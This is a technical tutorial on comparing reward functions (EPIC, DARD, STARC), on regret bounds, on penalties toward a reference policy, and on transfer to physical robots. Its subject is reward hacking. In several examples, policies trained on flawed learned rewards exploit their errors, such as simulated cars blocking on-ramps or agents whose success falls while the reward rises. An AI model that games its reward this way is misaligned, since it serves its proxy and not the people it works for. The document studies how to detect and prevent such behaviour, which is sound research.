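The proof of Theorem 1 begins like the one for EPIC, by showing that regret is at most a constant times the distance times the size of the canonical true reward. Skalse and colleagues then show that this size is at most a constant times the range of returns, by proving that the range is itself a norm on canonical rewards. The hard part is showing that only the zero reward has a range of zero. If a reward has a range of zero, all policies are equally good under it, as they are under the zero reward. By the policy-ordering theorem, the two rewards then differ only by shaping and redistribution. Canonicalisation removes both, so the canonical form is zero. In a finite-dimensional space, any two norms are within constant factors of each other, which gives the constant.

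### Policies as points and rewards as directions

The lower bound is easier to understand geometrically. As in the proof of the policy-ordering theorem, each policy has an occupancy measure, a list of discounted visit counts, and its expected return is a linear function of that list. The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. The polytope lies in a flat space with one dimension for each pairing of a state with an action beyond the first, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 dimensions on the slide.

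A reward is a direction in which the return rises. Any part of it at right angles to the flat space has no effect on which policies are better, and shaping and redistribution can change exactly these parts. Canonicalisation removes them and normalisation fixes the length of what is left, so the distance measures only the angle between two directions. The L2 distance of 1.85 between the true and the faulty reward corresponds to an angle of 135°, and the distance of 0.77 for the reward with partial credit corresponds to 45°.

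Let θ be the angle between the two rewards in the flat space. The polytope is solid, so it contains a ball of some diameter b. Take the two ends of a diameter that is perpendicular to the learned reward and as close as possible to the direction of the true reward. The policies at these points have the same return under the learned reward, but their true returns differ by b × sin θ times the length of the true reward. For angles above 90°, the loss is at least as large as at 90°. This gives the pair of policies that completeness requires.

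The shape of the polytope also affects what happens during training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a policy as it moves in the direction that increases a proxy reward fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, the true return also rises until the policy reaches a face of the polytope and has to continue along it. The true return can then fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that face. The same distance between rewards can therefore lower the true return in one environment but not in another.

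### Why all such distances agree up to constants

Suppose D₁ and D₂ are both sound and complete, where L₁ is the constant in D₁'s lower bound on regret and U₂ is the constant in D₂'s upper bound. The worst normalised regret for a pair of rewards is at least L₁D₁ and at most U₂D₂. Hence D₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)D₂, and swapping the roles of D₁ and D₂ gives a bound in the other direction. The two distances are therefore bilipschitz equivalent, meaning that each is at most a constant multiple of the other. Any sound and complete distance is equivalent to STARC in this way, so Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially.

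Because the bounds hold only up to constants, different STARC distances can give different values for the same two rewards. VAL gives a distance of 1.85 between the true and the faulty reward when it uses the policy that always stays, and 1.61 when it uses a policy that picks actions at random. A third canonicalisation, which picks the equivalent reward with the smallest L2 norm, gives 1.68, which corresponds to the actual angle of 114° in the polytope's flat space. It is convenient for proofs but takes a lot of computation in larger environments. Skalse and Abate later proved most of their results for all sound and complete distances at once, but had to fix one STARC distance as a standard to get specific numbers. An engineer who compares distances across experiments also has to use the same STARC distance throughout.

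### Why EPIC's bound misses normalised regret

The EPIC bound on regret is a constant times ‖R‖₂D, where ‖R‖₂ is the root mean square of the true reward. This norm depends on rewards for transitions the robot never makes, but the range of returns does not, so the norm can be large even when the range is tiny.

Suppose the true reward on the slide gives 1 for the impossible jump from position 0 to position 2, plus 0.001 whenever a step ends at position 2. The learned reward also gives 1 for the jump but subtracts 0.001 whenever a step ends at position 2. From position 0, true returns range from 0 to 0.009. A gripper trained on the learned reward avoids position 2, so its true return is 0 and its normalised regret is 1.

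With equal weight on all 27 combinations of position, action and next position, the norm of the true reward is about 0.33 and the EPIC distance is about 0.0017. The regret bound is 16 × 27 × 0.33 × 10 × 0.0017, or about 2.4. The bound holds, since the regret is 0.009, but it is more than 250 times the range of returns. If both reward values of 0.001 shrink to 0.0001, the EPIC distance also falls by a factor of ten, while the normalised regret stays at 1. Therefore, no constant multiple of the EPIC distance can bound normalised regret. The STARC distance is 2 in both cases, because the jump does not affect VAL.

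Skalse and colleagues use the same construction to prove that EPIC is not sound for any dynamics. They take a reward and its negative, shrink both, and add a large redistribution that doesn't affect any policy. They prefer to measure regret relative to the range because the units of reward are arbitrary, which is true of most learned rewards. If the reward is in meaningful units, such as the cost of damage, an engineer may not mind a policy that loses the whole range when the range is tiny, and an absolute bound like EPIC's is then more useful.

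EPIC is not complete either. The two rewards in the earlier example, which swap the amounts for a successful move and a slip, rank policies in the same order under any dynamics, but the EPIC distance between them is positive.

### The test in random environments

Skalse and colleagues included STARC in their test with 49,152 pairs of rewards, in which EPIC and DARD did about equally well, to see whether the theory matters in practice. The random environments had 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. In each environment, they drew pairs of random rewards and took 16 steps from the first reward in each pair towards the second, because otherwise nearly all comparisons would have been between unrelated rewards. They measured normalised regret from the optimal policies of the two rewards.

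The test covered 223 measures combining different canonicalisations with different norms. In the table of correlations with regret, "VAL without averaging" uses R(s, a, s') + γV(s') − V(s), which removes shaping but not redistribution. The last column gives the best result across all choices of norms, including norms that weight each transition by its probability.

| Canonicalisation | L2 norms | L1 norms | Best norms |
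|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

VAL did better than EPIC's canonicalisation for 40 of the 42 combinations of norms, though much of the difference between the usual versions comes from the norms. DARD with its best norms has a higher correlation than VAL with L2 norms, and better norms also improve EPIC. Poor norms lower the correlation far more than good norms raise it, and one combination reduces EPIC's to 0.052. For VAL, omitting normalisation is even worse than using poor norms, and its correlation then never exceeds 0.171.

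The environments also favour distances that ignore impossible transitions. From any state, an action can lead to only about five of the 32 states on average, but the random rewards have independent values for all 32. Most of what EPIC averages is therefore noise from transitions that no policy can encounter. With L2 norms, weighting by transition probability removes this noise and raises EPIC's correlation from 0.778 to 0.823. The noise would be smaller for a learned reward that changes little with the next state. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* calls STARC's advantage marginal, which is fair for the best norms but understates the gap between the versions that people normally use.

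### Reacher

Skalse and colleagues also estimated STARC distances for hand-written rewards in Reacher, the simulated robot arm. They used VAL with random actions, a neural network for V, and L2 norms. The true reward penalises large actions and the distance from the arm's tip to the target.

| Reward compared with the true reward | Estimated distance | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped version | 0.90 | 0 |
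| Second, less important target added | 1.26 | Small |
| Random reward | 1.38 | About 1.41 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The order is as expected, but the numbers are badly off. The shaped version should be at 0, and a distance of 0.90 would be 0.45 on EPIC's scale. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimate sums absolute values, so all noise makes it larger, but that doesn't explain why the estimate for the negative reward is too small. A more likely cause is that the networks for V make separate errors for each reward. These errors weaken the correlation between the canonical rewards, whether positive or negative, which moves every estimate towards 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards.

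An engineer can still use such estimates to rank learned rewards but can't put them into a regret bound. A simple check is to shape the true reward with a random potential and estimate the shaped reward's distance from the original. If the estimate is far from zero, V needs more training or more data.

The paper's appendix describes another reward for Reacher that equals the true reward on possible transitions and is random elsewhere. It would have tested STARC's main advantage over EPIC, but the results table doesn't include it.

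### What the missing constants cost

The proof of Theorem 1 only shows that U exists, but its steps can be used to calculate a value of U for the slide. Two normalised rewards at an L2 distance of D differ by at most D for any position and action, so the returns of any policy differ by at most 10D. Switching rewards twice doubles this to 20D. Undoing the normalisation multiplies it by 14.1, and dividing by the range of 9 gives a normalised regret of at most about 31D. Normalised regret can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.032.

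Suppose the learned reward gives a credit of 0.03 for ending at position 1. The distance is then 0.031, and the bound allows a loss of 97% of the possible return. But the credits add at most 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 to any return, so a policy that the learned reward ranks higher can be at most 0.3 worse. That is about 3% of the range, so the bound is about thirty times too high.

The problem grows with the number of states. After L2 normalisation, a typical entry of a canonical reward with N state-action combinations is about 1/√N. A distance of 0.01 could come from an error of 0.01 on a single combination, which is 0.01 × √N times the typical entry. Reacher has 11 state variables and 2 action variables, so a coarse grid with ten levels per variable has 10¹³ combinations. The error could then be about 30,000 times as large as a typical entry, and a policy might spend most of its time where the error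 is. The L1 norm, which did well in the random environments, allows an even larger single error.

One STARC distance has a constant that doesn't depend on the number of states. If each canonical reward is divided by its range of returns and the distance is the largest difference at any state and action, the same proof gives U = 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 on the slide. But to compute the range, an engineer has to find the best and worst policies under each reward, which a distance is meant to make unnecessary. A few thousand samples can also easily miss the largest difference.

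In a continuous environment the constants may not exist, since different norms no longer stay within constant factors of each other. Skalse and colleagues note that STARC distances can still be computed there, as in Reacher, but their theorems don't apply, and they list an extension as future work. Completeness is similarly limited. Without a value for L, an engineer who finds a large distance knows that some switch of policies loses return, but not how much, or whether training is likely to make that switch.

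*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, which uses a STARC distance with L2 normalisation, notes that the distance between almost all pairs of rewards is close to 0.5. We should therefore expect a reward that has nothing to do with the task to be about 0.5 from the true reward.

### Reward comparisons in 2026

Recent work on learned and designed rewards still tends to use EPIC. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning vision-language models to give rewards lowered the EPIC distance between their rewards and the true reward in every environment tested.

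*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives reason to doubt that such distances predict performance. It tested methods that revise a reward over several rounds on simulated robot tasks from Meta-World and MuJoCo, and compared the best reward from each round with the benchmark's own reward. The policies improved, but the rewards got no closer to the benchmark's. The rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo, though it ranged from −0.4 to +0.4 on individual tasks.

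This doesn't contradict the theory, because EPIC's bound doesn't constrain regret for rewards that are far from the reference. The coverage was also narrow, with 1,024 transitions from runs of competent policies. STARC's lower bound would not guarantee a correlation either, because it concerns the worst pair of policies, while the benchmark scores only the policy that training produced.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) scores how similarly the learned and the true reward rank a set of trajectories, instead of measuring a distance between reward values. Like STARC, this score accounts for bad behaviour as well as the best, and it needs neither a trained policy nor a value function. But when outcomes are random, a learned reward can rank trajectories correctly and still rank policies incorrectly. The earlier learned reward that overvalued the best outcome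 of a gamble ranks all the outcomes correctly and still makes the robot gamble. STARC would detect this error, because VAL averages over the outcomes of each action.

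## Checking the reward's data against the states the policy will visit

EPIC, DARD and STARC compare a learned reward with a true reward that the engineer can evaluate on any transition. Outside benchmarks, the engineer usually has only labels for some recorded behaviour, and so can measure only the learned reward's average error on held-out labels (the test error). *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) proves that a low enough expected test error guarantees low regret. It also proves that for any fixed error, there are realistic datasets on which a learned reward can have a test error that low and a policy trained on it can still have high regret (an "error-regret mismatch"). This happens mainly because training moves the policy to states that are rare in the data.

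### How low the test error has to be

The theorems concern rewards that depend only on the state and the action. Let D(s, a) be the share of the data in which the robot takes action a in state s, and let R be the true reward and R̂ the learned one. The error is the average of |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| over D, divided by the range of the true reward, max R − min R. D is safe for an error ε and a regret L if every learned reward with an error of at most ε leads to a normalised regret below L, assuming that training finds an optimal policy for the learned reward.

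If D gives every state-action pair a positive probability, then for any L above 0 there is an ε above 0 for which D is safe. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives a sufficient condition:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (max G − min G)/(max R − min R) × min D × L

Here G is the expected return under the true reward, and min D is the share of the rarest pair in the data.

These terms can be derived in a few steps. As in the proof of EPIC's bound, the trained policy is optimal for the learned reward, so its return under that reward is at least as high as the truly optimal policy's. The true return lost is therefore at most the sum of (d₁ − d₂)(R − R̂) over all pairs, where d₁ and d₂ are the discounted visit counts of the truly optimal policy and the trained one. No count exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most the total error over all pairs divided by 1 − γ. The total error is at most the average error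 divided by min D. This argument gives the condition without the √2, which is consistent with Fluri and colleagues' finding that their condition is tight up to that factor.

On the slide, with equal weight on the nine pairs and a start at position 0, the condition is ε < 0.071L. It guarantees a normalised regret below 0.1 only if the average error is below 0.7% of the reward's range. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 0.9 for staying at position 0. Its average error is 0.9/9 = 0.1, and staying there forever earns 0.9 × 10 = 9, as much as going to position 2. Training may therefore produce a gripper that never moves. With any average error below 0.1, the best policies still earn the most under the learned reward, so for small L the condition is stricter than necessary on this slide.

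The result is much worse when the data is uneven. If staying at position 0 makes up only 0.1% of the data, the same mistake adds only 0.0009 to the average error, and the regret can still be 1. A robot with many states always has rare pairs. On the coarse grid for Reacher with 10¹³ combinations, the rarest pair makes up at most 10⁻¹³ of the data, so guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 10⁻¹⁴.

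### How a bad policy comes to look best

The negative result applies to any fixed ε and L. The construction has three steps:

1. Pick a policy with a normalised regret of at least L and list the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Choose a data distribution that gives the whole list a probability below ε.
3. Let the learned reward equal the true reward off the list and the highest true reward on it.

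The learned reward is wrong only on the list, and by at most the full range of the true reward, so its average error is below ε. Under the learned reward, the bad policy earns the highest possible reward at every step, so it is optimal.

Suppose ε = 0.01, staying at position 0 makes up 0.9% of the gripper's data, and the learned reward for staying there is 1. The average error is 0.009, which is below ε. Under the learned reward, staying at position 0 earns 10, while going to position 2 earns 9. Checking for outliers will not reveal the error, because every value of the learned reward lies within the range of the true reward.

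Collecting different data may not help if there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two of them share a state-action pair. The probabilities that the data assigns to each policy's state-action pairs then sum to at most 1, so at least one policy's pairs have a total probability of ε or less, and the construction works for that policy. On the slide, three such policies are staying at position 0, pushing left at position 0, and moving to position 1 to stay there. No dataset is therefore safe if the engineer accepts an average error of a third of the range. If the engineer accepts only 1%, the same argument needs a hundred such policies, which is plausible for a robot arm with millions of possible first actions.

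Fluri and colleagues also found the exact conditions for safety without regularisation. The conditions are linear inequalities in D. For the slide, one of them is 0.9 × D(0, stay) > ε. Computing them requires the true reward, the dynamics and the set of bad policies, so it is feasible only for toy problems.

These are worst-case results, with reward learning treated as a black box. A dataset counts as unsafe if a single harmful reward fits it, however unlikely a network is to learn that reward. Lukas Fluri leaves open how often such cases explain failures in practice. Training on preferences instead of numerical labels does not avoid the problem, because many common training objectives are also low whenever the average error is low.

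### Penalising departures from a reference policy

Engineers often start from a reference policy that works fairly well, such as one trained on demonstrations, and penalise the new policy for departing from it. Training then maximises the learned return minus λω(π), where ω(π) is smallest for the reference policy and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

For this kind of training, Fluri and colleagues again prove a positive and a negative theorem. If the data cover every pair and the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalised true return, a low enough error guarantees a lower regret than the reference policy's, though the trained policy may still be poor. The negative theorem concerns a deterministic policy with the maximum regret of 1. If the pairs that policy visits make up at most ε/(1 + C) of the data, where C is a constant that depends on the environment, the penalty and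 L, then some learned reward with an error of at most ε leads to a regret of at least L despite the penalty. These pairs have to be rarer than they would without the penalty, because the error on them has to be large enough to outweigh it.

Suppose that at every position the gripper's reference policy chooses right 98% of the time, left 1% and stay 1%. Starting from position 0, its return is 8.87 and its normalised regret is 0.014. The reward is learned from this policy's own runs, weighted by discounted time, and staying at position 0 makes up 0.10% of that data. If the learned reward is correct except that it assigns a value of 2 to staying at position 0, its average error on the data is 0.2% of the range.

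A common penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. For a gripper that always stays, the divergence is ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 per step. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.46 per step, so staying at position 0 is worth 10 × (2 − 0.46) = 15.4, while going to position 2 is worth about 9. Penalised training therefore turns a nearly optimal policy into one that never moves. Raising λ to 1 would prevent this, but a learned reward of 6 for the same pair would then produce a regret above 0.9, even though the average error would still be only 0.6%.

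The theorem therefore shows that no penalty of fixed strength makes every dataset safe. It leaves open whether a penalty helps on a particular dataset, and whether one can choose a safe penalty to suit the data, because the unsafe dataset can depend on the penalty. Another theorem in the paper covers data collected by the reference policy itself, for tasks with a single choice, such as one chatbot reply to a prompt. It shows that preference learning with a KL penalty is unsafe if every situation has a bad action that the reference policy chooses rarely enough.

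### A bound based on correlation with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, obtain a guarantee by matching the penalty to the data. They assume that the learned and true rewards have a correlation r above 0 on the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. They measure how far a new policy departs from it by the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures:

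χ² = Σ (μ_π(s, a) − μ_ref(s, a))² / μ_ref(s, a)

Here μ(s, a) is the share of discounted time that a policy spends on a pair. Let J and Ĵ be the average true and learned rewards per step, which are the returns times 1 − γ, and let σ and σ̂ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. If the new policy never visits a pair that the reference policy never visits, then

(J(π) − J(ref))/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(ref))/σ̂ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

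To prove this, Laidlaw and colleagues standardise the true reward and the learned reward to Z and Ẑ, which each have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Ẑ − rZ then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under that policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its mean under the new policy is at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

An engineer can therefore maximise Ĵ(π) − λ√χ² with λ = σ̂√(1 − r²). In the gripper example, r is 0.98 and λ is 0.064. The next table compares the two penalties, with all values converted back to returns:

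| Policy | True return | Learned return | Minus KL penalty | Minus chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8.87 | 8.89 | 8.89 | 8.89 |
| Always right | 9 | 9 | 8.98 | 8.91 |
| Always stay | 0 | 20 | 15.4 | 0.10 |

The chi-squared penalty rejects the gripper that always stays, because χ² divides by the tiny share of time the reference policy spends on that pair. For the gripper that always moves right, the inequality guarantees that return rises by at least 0.013, and it actually rises by 0.127.

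The weak point is the correlation r, which the engineer has to estimate from labels. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that r is at least 1 − ε if the mean squared error is at most ε times the variance of the true reward. But a sample of 1,000 pairs drawn from the reference policy's visits misses the faulty pair 36% of the time. When that happens, the estimate of r is exactly 1, so λ is 0 and nothing restrains the policy. A cautious engineer should use a lower r than the labels suggest.

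The bound also compares the new policy with the reference policy, not with the best one, so it limits regret only if the reference policy is close to optimal. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which a better policy exists but no policy makes the right-hand side positive. They also prove that penalties on action probabilities can't give a comparable guarantee, because a small change in actions can lead to very different states.

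They tested the penalties in five environments with a known true reward and a flawed substitute. In the traffic simulation, the substitute was average speed, and training without a penalty produced automated cars that blocked motorway on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast. In the chatbot task, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the substitute. The table shows median true rewards over five random seeds, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

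| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

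Without a penalty, every policy did worse than its reference policy. The chi-squared penalty on state-action pairs did better than the KL penalty on actions in all five cases, though only slightly for the chatbot. A version that counted only states did worse than the KL penalty on traffic, at −2.18. These results use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward in each case, but an engineer outside a benchmark can't use the true reward for tuning. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy seemed to work over a wider range of strengths, which makes tuning less critical.

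Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the learned one. This replaces χ² in the inequality with a slightly smaller term. For the gripper that always stays, the original inequality bounds the loss at 8.95, while the new one bounds it at 8.87, which is the actual loss. They report better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. But neither approach gives a guarantee for pairs that the reference policy never visits, where the worst reward can be arbitrarily low.

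### Comparing the data with the trained policy's runs

After training, the engineer only has to check the policy that the reward produced, rather than every policy it might have produced. The engineer can run that policy, in simulation if the robot could do damage, and compare the states and actions it visits with the reward's data. Laidlaw and colleagues make a similar comparison during training, using a classifier that learns to distinguish the new policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of examples from each policy, its log-odds for a pair estimate the logarithm of the ratio between the pair's frequencies under the two policies. The same kind of classifier can compare the policy's runs with the reward's data.

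These ratios give a regret bound, as EPIC's constant K does, but for known policies. Suppose the trained policy visits each pair at most κ₁ times as often as it appears in the data, and a trusted policy at most κ₂ times as often. If the learned reward ranks the trained policy at least as high as the trusted one, the trained policy's true return is lower by at most (κ₁ + κ₂)ε(max R − min R)/(1 − γ). In the gripper example, the reference policy is the trusted one, and κ₂ is 1. For the policy that always moves right, κ₁ is 1.04, so its return can be at most 0.04 lower than the reference policy's. For the policy that always stays, κ₁ is 973, and the bound is uninformative because the reward's data cover almost nothing of what this policy does.

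Robot experiments show why testing a reward model on demonstrations is not enough. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, tested Robometer, a general reward model for robots, on LIBERO-Long, a set of long simulated manipulation tasks. After fine-tuning, Robometer scored 0.98 out of 1 on how steadily its reward rose along expert demonstrations, while their own model scored 0.77. But training on Robometer's reward lowered the policy's success rate by 13.8 percentage points, while training on theirs raised it by 10.8. Training on the actual outcome alone also lowered the success rate, by 1.4 points, so the training process may account for a small part of the drop with Robometer.

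In one failed run, the robot tipped over a bowl, and Robometer's scores stayed high. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in rewards that estimate progress along a successful run. Demonstrations contain few such mistakes, so testing a reward on them rarely exposes this weakness.

### Relabelling and retraining

If the policy's runs are rare in the data, the engineer can label them, add them to the data and retrain both the reward and the policy. The new labels also measure the policy's true return directly. For the gripper that always stays, one labelled run shows that staying at position 0 earns 0 instead of 2. The next policy may exploit a different error, so the engineer has to repeat the check. On the slide this can happen only a few times, but on a robot the reward could be wrong in far more places.

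Wu and colleagues tested repeated retraining on real robots, alternating between updating the reward model on the policy's new runs and training the policy on the updated reward. Overall success was 8% to 12% higher than with a fixed reward model, and 15% to 20% higher in conditions outside the training data. These results are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of better coverage, because the fixed model was trained on the same accumulated runs, and because the reward in both cases is the current policy's probability of success, which changes as the policy improves even if the model makes no errors.

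Collecting more data before training starts can also reduce the problem. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a text agent whose reward model was trained on too little data, 10,000 runs. The learned reward kept rising on validation data while the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70%.

A repaired reward can fail again if training runs longer. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), policies trained from scratch on repaired rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic, insulin dosing and a pandemic. But the insulin policy got worse when it was trained for many more steps than during the repair. The engineer should therefore repeat the coverage check on the final policy.

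### Comparing with a second reward model

An engineer who cannot label all the new runs can still compare two learned rewards on those runs, since this requires no labels. If the two rewards are a distance d apart, the triangle inequality implies that at least one is d/2 or more from the true reward. For example, the slide reward with a partial credit of 0.5 and the faulty reward that favours position 1 have an EPIC distance of 0.71, so at least one must be 0.35 or more from the true reward. Their actual distances from the true reward are 0.26 and 0.87.

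All three distances must use the same coverage distribution, and the choice of distribution matters as much as it did for the Mirage reward. Suppose the second model is correct and the first overvalues staying at position 0, as in the example with the penalties. Their correlation is 0.98 on the reference policy's data, but −0.66 on an equal mixture of those data and runs in which the gripper always stays.

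A small distance is much weaker evidence, because two models trained on the same labels can make the same mistake. Training the second model on separately collected data makes a shared mistake less likely. A large distance is useful even if the engineer doesn't know which model is wrong, because the transitions where the models disagree most are the ones to label next.

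## Checking the assumptions about dynamics on a physical robot

Good data coverage does not guarantee low regret on a physical robot, because the bounds also depend on how the robot moves and what its sensors register. The main results differ in what they require:

| Result | Dynamics | States | What the policy observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping preserves the ranking of policies | Any | Any, if the potential is bounded | Anything |
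| EPIC's regret bound | Any for which the coverage constant K is valid | Finitely many, or continuous with Lipschitz rewards | Anything, if both rewards use the full state |
| STARC's upper bound | Those used to compute the distance | Finitely many | Anything, if both rewards use the full state |
| STARC's lower bound | Those used to compute the distance | Finitely many | The full state |

Few robots meet the stricter requirements. Friction changes with wear and load, positions are continuous, and sensors miss some of what matters.

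### A reward that is right at one slip rate and wrong at another

STARC treats next-state redistribution as harmless, which is correct only under the dynamics used to compute the distance. In the earlier example of the worn slide, moves to the right from position 1 succeed 80% of the time. At that success rate, a learned reward ranks all policies correctly if it differs from the true one only in giving 0.5 for a success and 2 for a slip. As the slide wears further, the expected learned reward for an attempt rises while the expected true reward falls.

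| | 80% success | 30% success |
|---|---|---|
| Average true reward for an attempt | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Average learned reward for an attempt | 0.8 | 1.55 |
| Best action at position 2 under the learned reward | Stay | Move left and try again |
| True return of the policy trained on the learned reward | 8.8 | 2.1 |
| Best possible true return | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| STARC distance | 0 | 0.55 |
| EPIC distance | 0.41 | 0.41 |

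Once the success rate falls below about 36%, a gripper trained on the learned reward leaves the goal to slip again. At 30%, starting from position 0, it loses 71% of the possible return. The STARC distance, computed with random actions as VAL's fixed policy, rises from 0 to 0.55. The EPIC distance, with equal weight on all 27 combinations, does not depend on the slip rate, so it gives the same warning at a success rate of 80%, where it is a false alarm, as at 30%, where it is justified.

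If the EPIC distance is large but the STARC distance is small, the two rewards may therefore differ in ways that don't show up under the present dynamics. The next step is to recompute the STARC distance for the full range of slip rates that the robot may encounter. Skalse and colleagues advise using the dynamics of the environment in which the reward will be used, and they don't consider this a meaningful limitation, because VAL only needs samples. But collecting samples for a worn or overloaded arm means running the arm in that condition. Skalse and colleagues also describe similar distances that don't use the dynamics but have weaker guarantees.

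### How much regret a wrong simulator adds

Engineers often compute the distance and train the policy in a simulator before running the policy on the robot. The simulation lemma bounds the resulting loss in performance. It assumes that for every state and action, the simulator's distribution of next states is within a total variation distance ε of the real one. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. It is also the lowest probability of disagreement achievable by pairing simulated outcomes with real ones. If a move succeeds 80% of the time in the simulator and 75% on the slide, ε is 0.05.

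Let the same policy run in both places with paired outcomes. While the two runs agree, the policy chooses the same actions in both, and the next states agree with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The first t + 1 transitions therefore all agree with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^(t+1). If W is the difference between the highest and the lowest reward, the expected rewards at time t differ by at most W(1 − (1 − ε)^(t+1)). The discounted sum of these differences is

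δ = Wε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε))

For small ε this is close to Wε/(1 − γ)², the more familiar form of the lemma. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how many steps can introduce an error, and the other reflects how long the effects of an error can last.

Suppose a distance guarantees a regret of at most B in the simulator. Moving from the simulator to the robot can raise the return of the best policy by δ and lower the return of the trained policy by δ, so the regret on the robot is at most B + 2δ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the extra loss 2δ is:

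| Mismatch per step, ε | γ = 0.9 (returns up to 10) | γ = 0.99 (returns up to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 101 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 168 |

At γ = 0.99, a simulator that is wrong once in a hundred steps gives no guarantee at all.

The estimate of δ is exact in some cases. If the real gripper has a 1% chance per step of jamming permanently where it earns no reward, the return for resting at position 2 falls from 10 to 9.08, and δ is 0.92. But most mismatches are less serious. When the success rate on the worn slide drops from 80% to 75%, the lemma allows the best return from position 0 to fall by 3.4, but it falls only from 8.78 to 8.71, because a slip wastes only one step and the gripper can try again.

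To estimate ε, the engineer can put the simulator in states recorded on the robot, repeat the recorded actions and compare the outcomes. If a deterministic simulator had a 1% mismatch, the chance that 300 test steps would all agree is only 5%, so 300 matches are reasonable evidence that ε is below 0.01 for the state and action tested. The proof only uses the states and actions that the two policies visit, so the engineer does not have to test the rest.

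### Retraining a learned reward under new dynamics

An engineer can also retrain the policy on the robot to adapt it to the real dynamics, but this works only if the learned reward remains valid there. Shaping is harmless under any dynamics, but only if the shaping term depends on the state the robot actually reaches. If a reward model takes only the state and action as input, any shaping it learns depends on the training dynamics. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a reward can cease to be equivalent to the true one once the dynamics change.

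On the original slide, the shaped reward with Φ = (0, 5, 10) gives 4.5 for moving right from position 0. A model without access to the next state learns to give 4.5 for the attempt. Suppose the slide starts to stick at position 0, so that half of these attempts fail. Failed attempts still earn 4.5, so the best policy under the learned reward is to push right at position 0 and, whenever the gripper reaches position 1, go back and push again. This policy's true return is 0, although 8.2 is possible. If the shaping term used the actual next state, a failed push would earn 0 and the gripper would still go to position 2, as it would under a state-action reward without shaping.

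Fu and colleagues' remedy is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning with a reward that depends only on the current state. The method trains a classifier to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's runs. The classifier's score is g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), so h can absorb the shaping, and the engineer keeps only g as the reward. If the moves are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, ideal training makes g equal to the true reward plus a constant. The slide's true reward meets the state-only condition because shaping and scaling turn a reward for ending a step at position 2 into a reward for starting a step there.

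By the theorem behind this method, a learned state-only reward that explains optimal behaviour in one environment differs from the true reward only by a constant, so it works under all dynamics. The proof links any two states that can both follow the same state, and it requires a chain of links between every pair of states. The slide meets this condition because all three positions can follow position 1. A machine that must move one place in either direction around a ring of four at every step fails it, because an even place and an odd place can never follow the same place.

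The proof is sound for deterministic transitions but has a gap when transitions are random. Two state-only rewards that explain the same behaviour can differ by γE[f(s')] − f(s) if this amount is the same for every action. This forces f to be equal at all linked states when transitions are deterministic, but only forces its average to be equal across actions when they are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a two-state environment in which the next state is state 0 with probability 75%, whatever the agent does. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Its negative explains the agent's behaviour equally well, because actions don't affect the next state. Both rewards are state-only and the two states are linked, so this is a counterexample to the theorem as stated.

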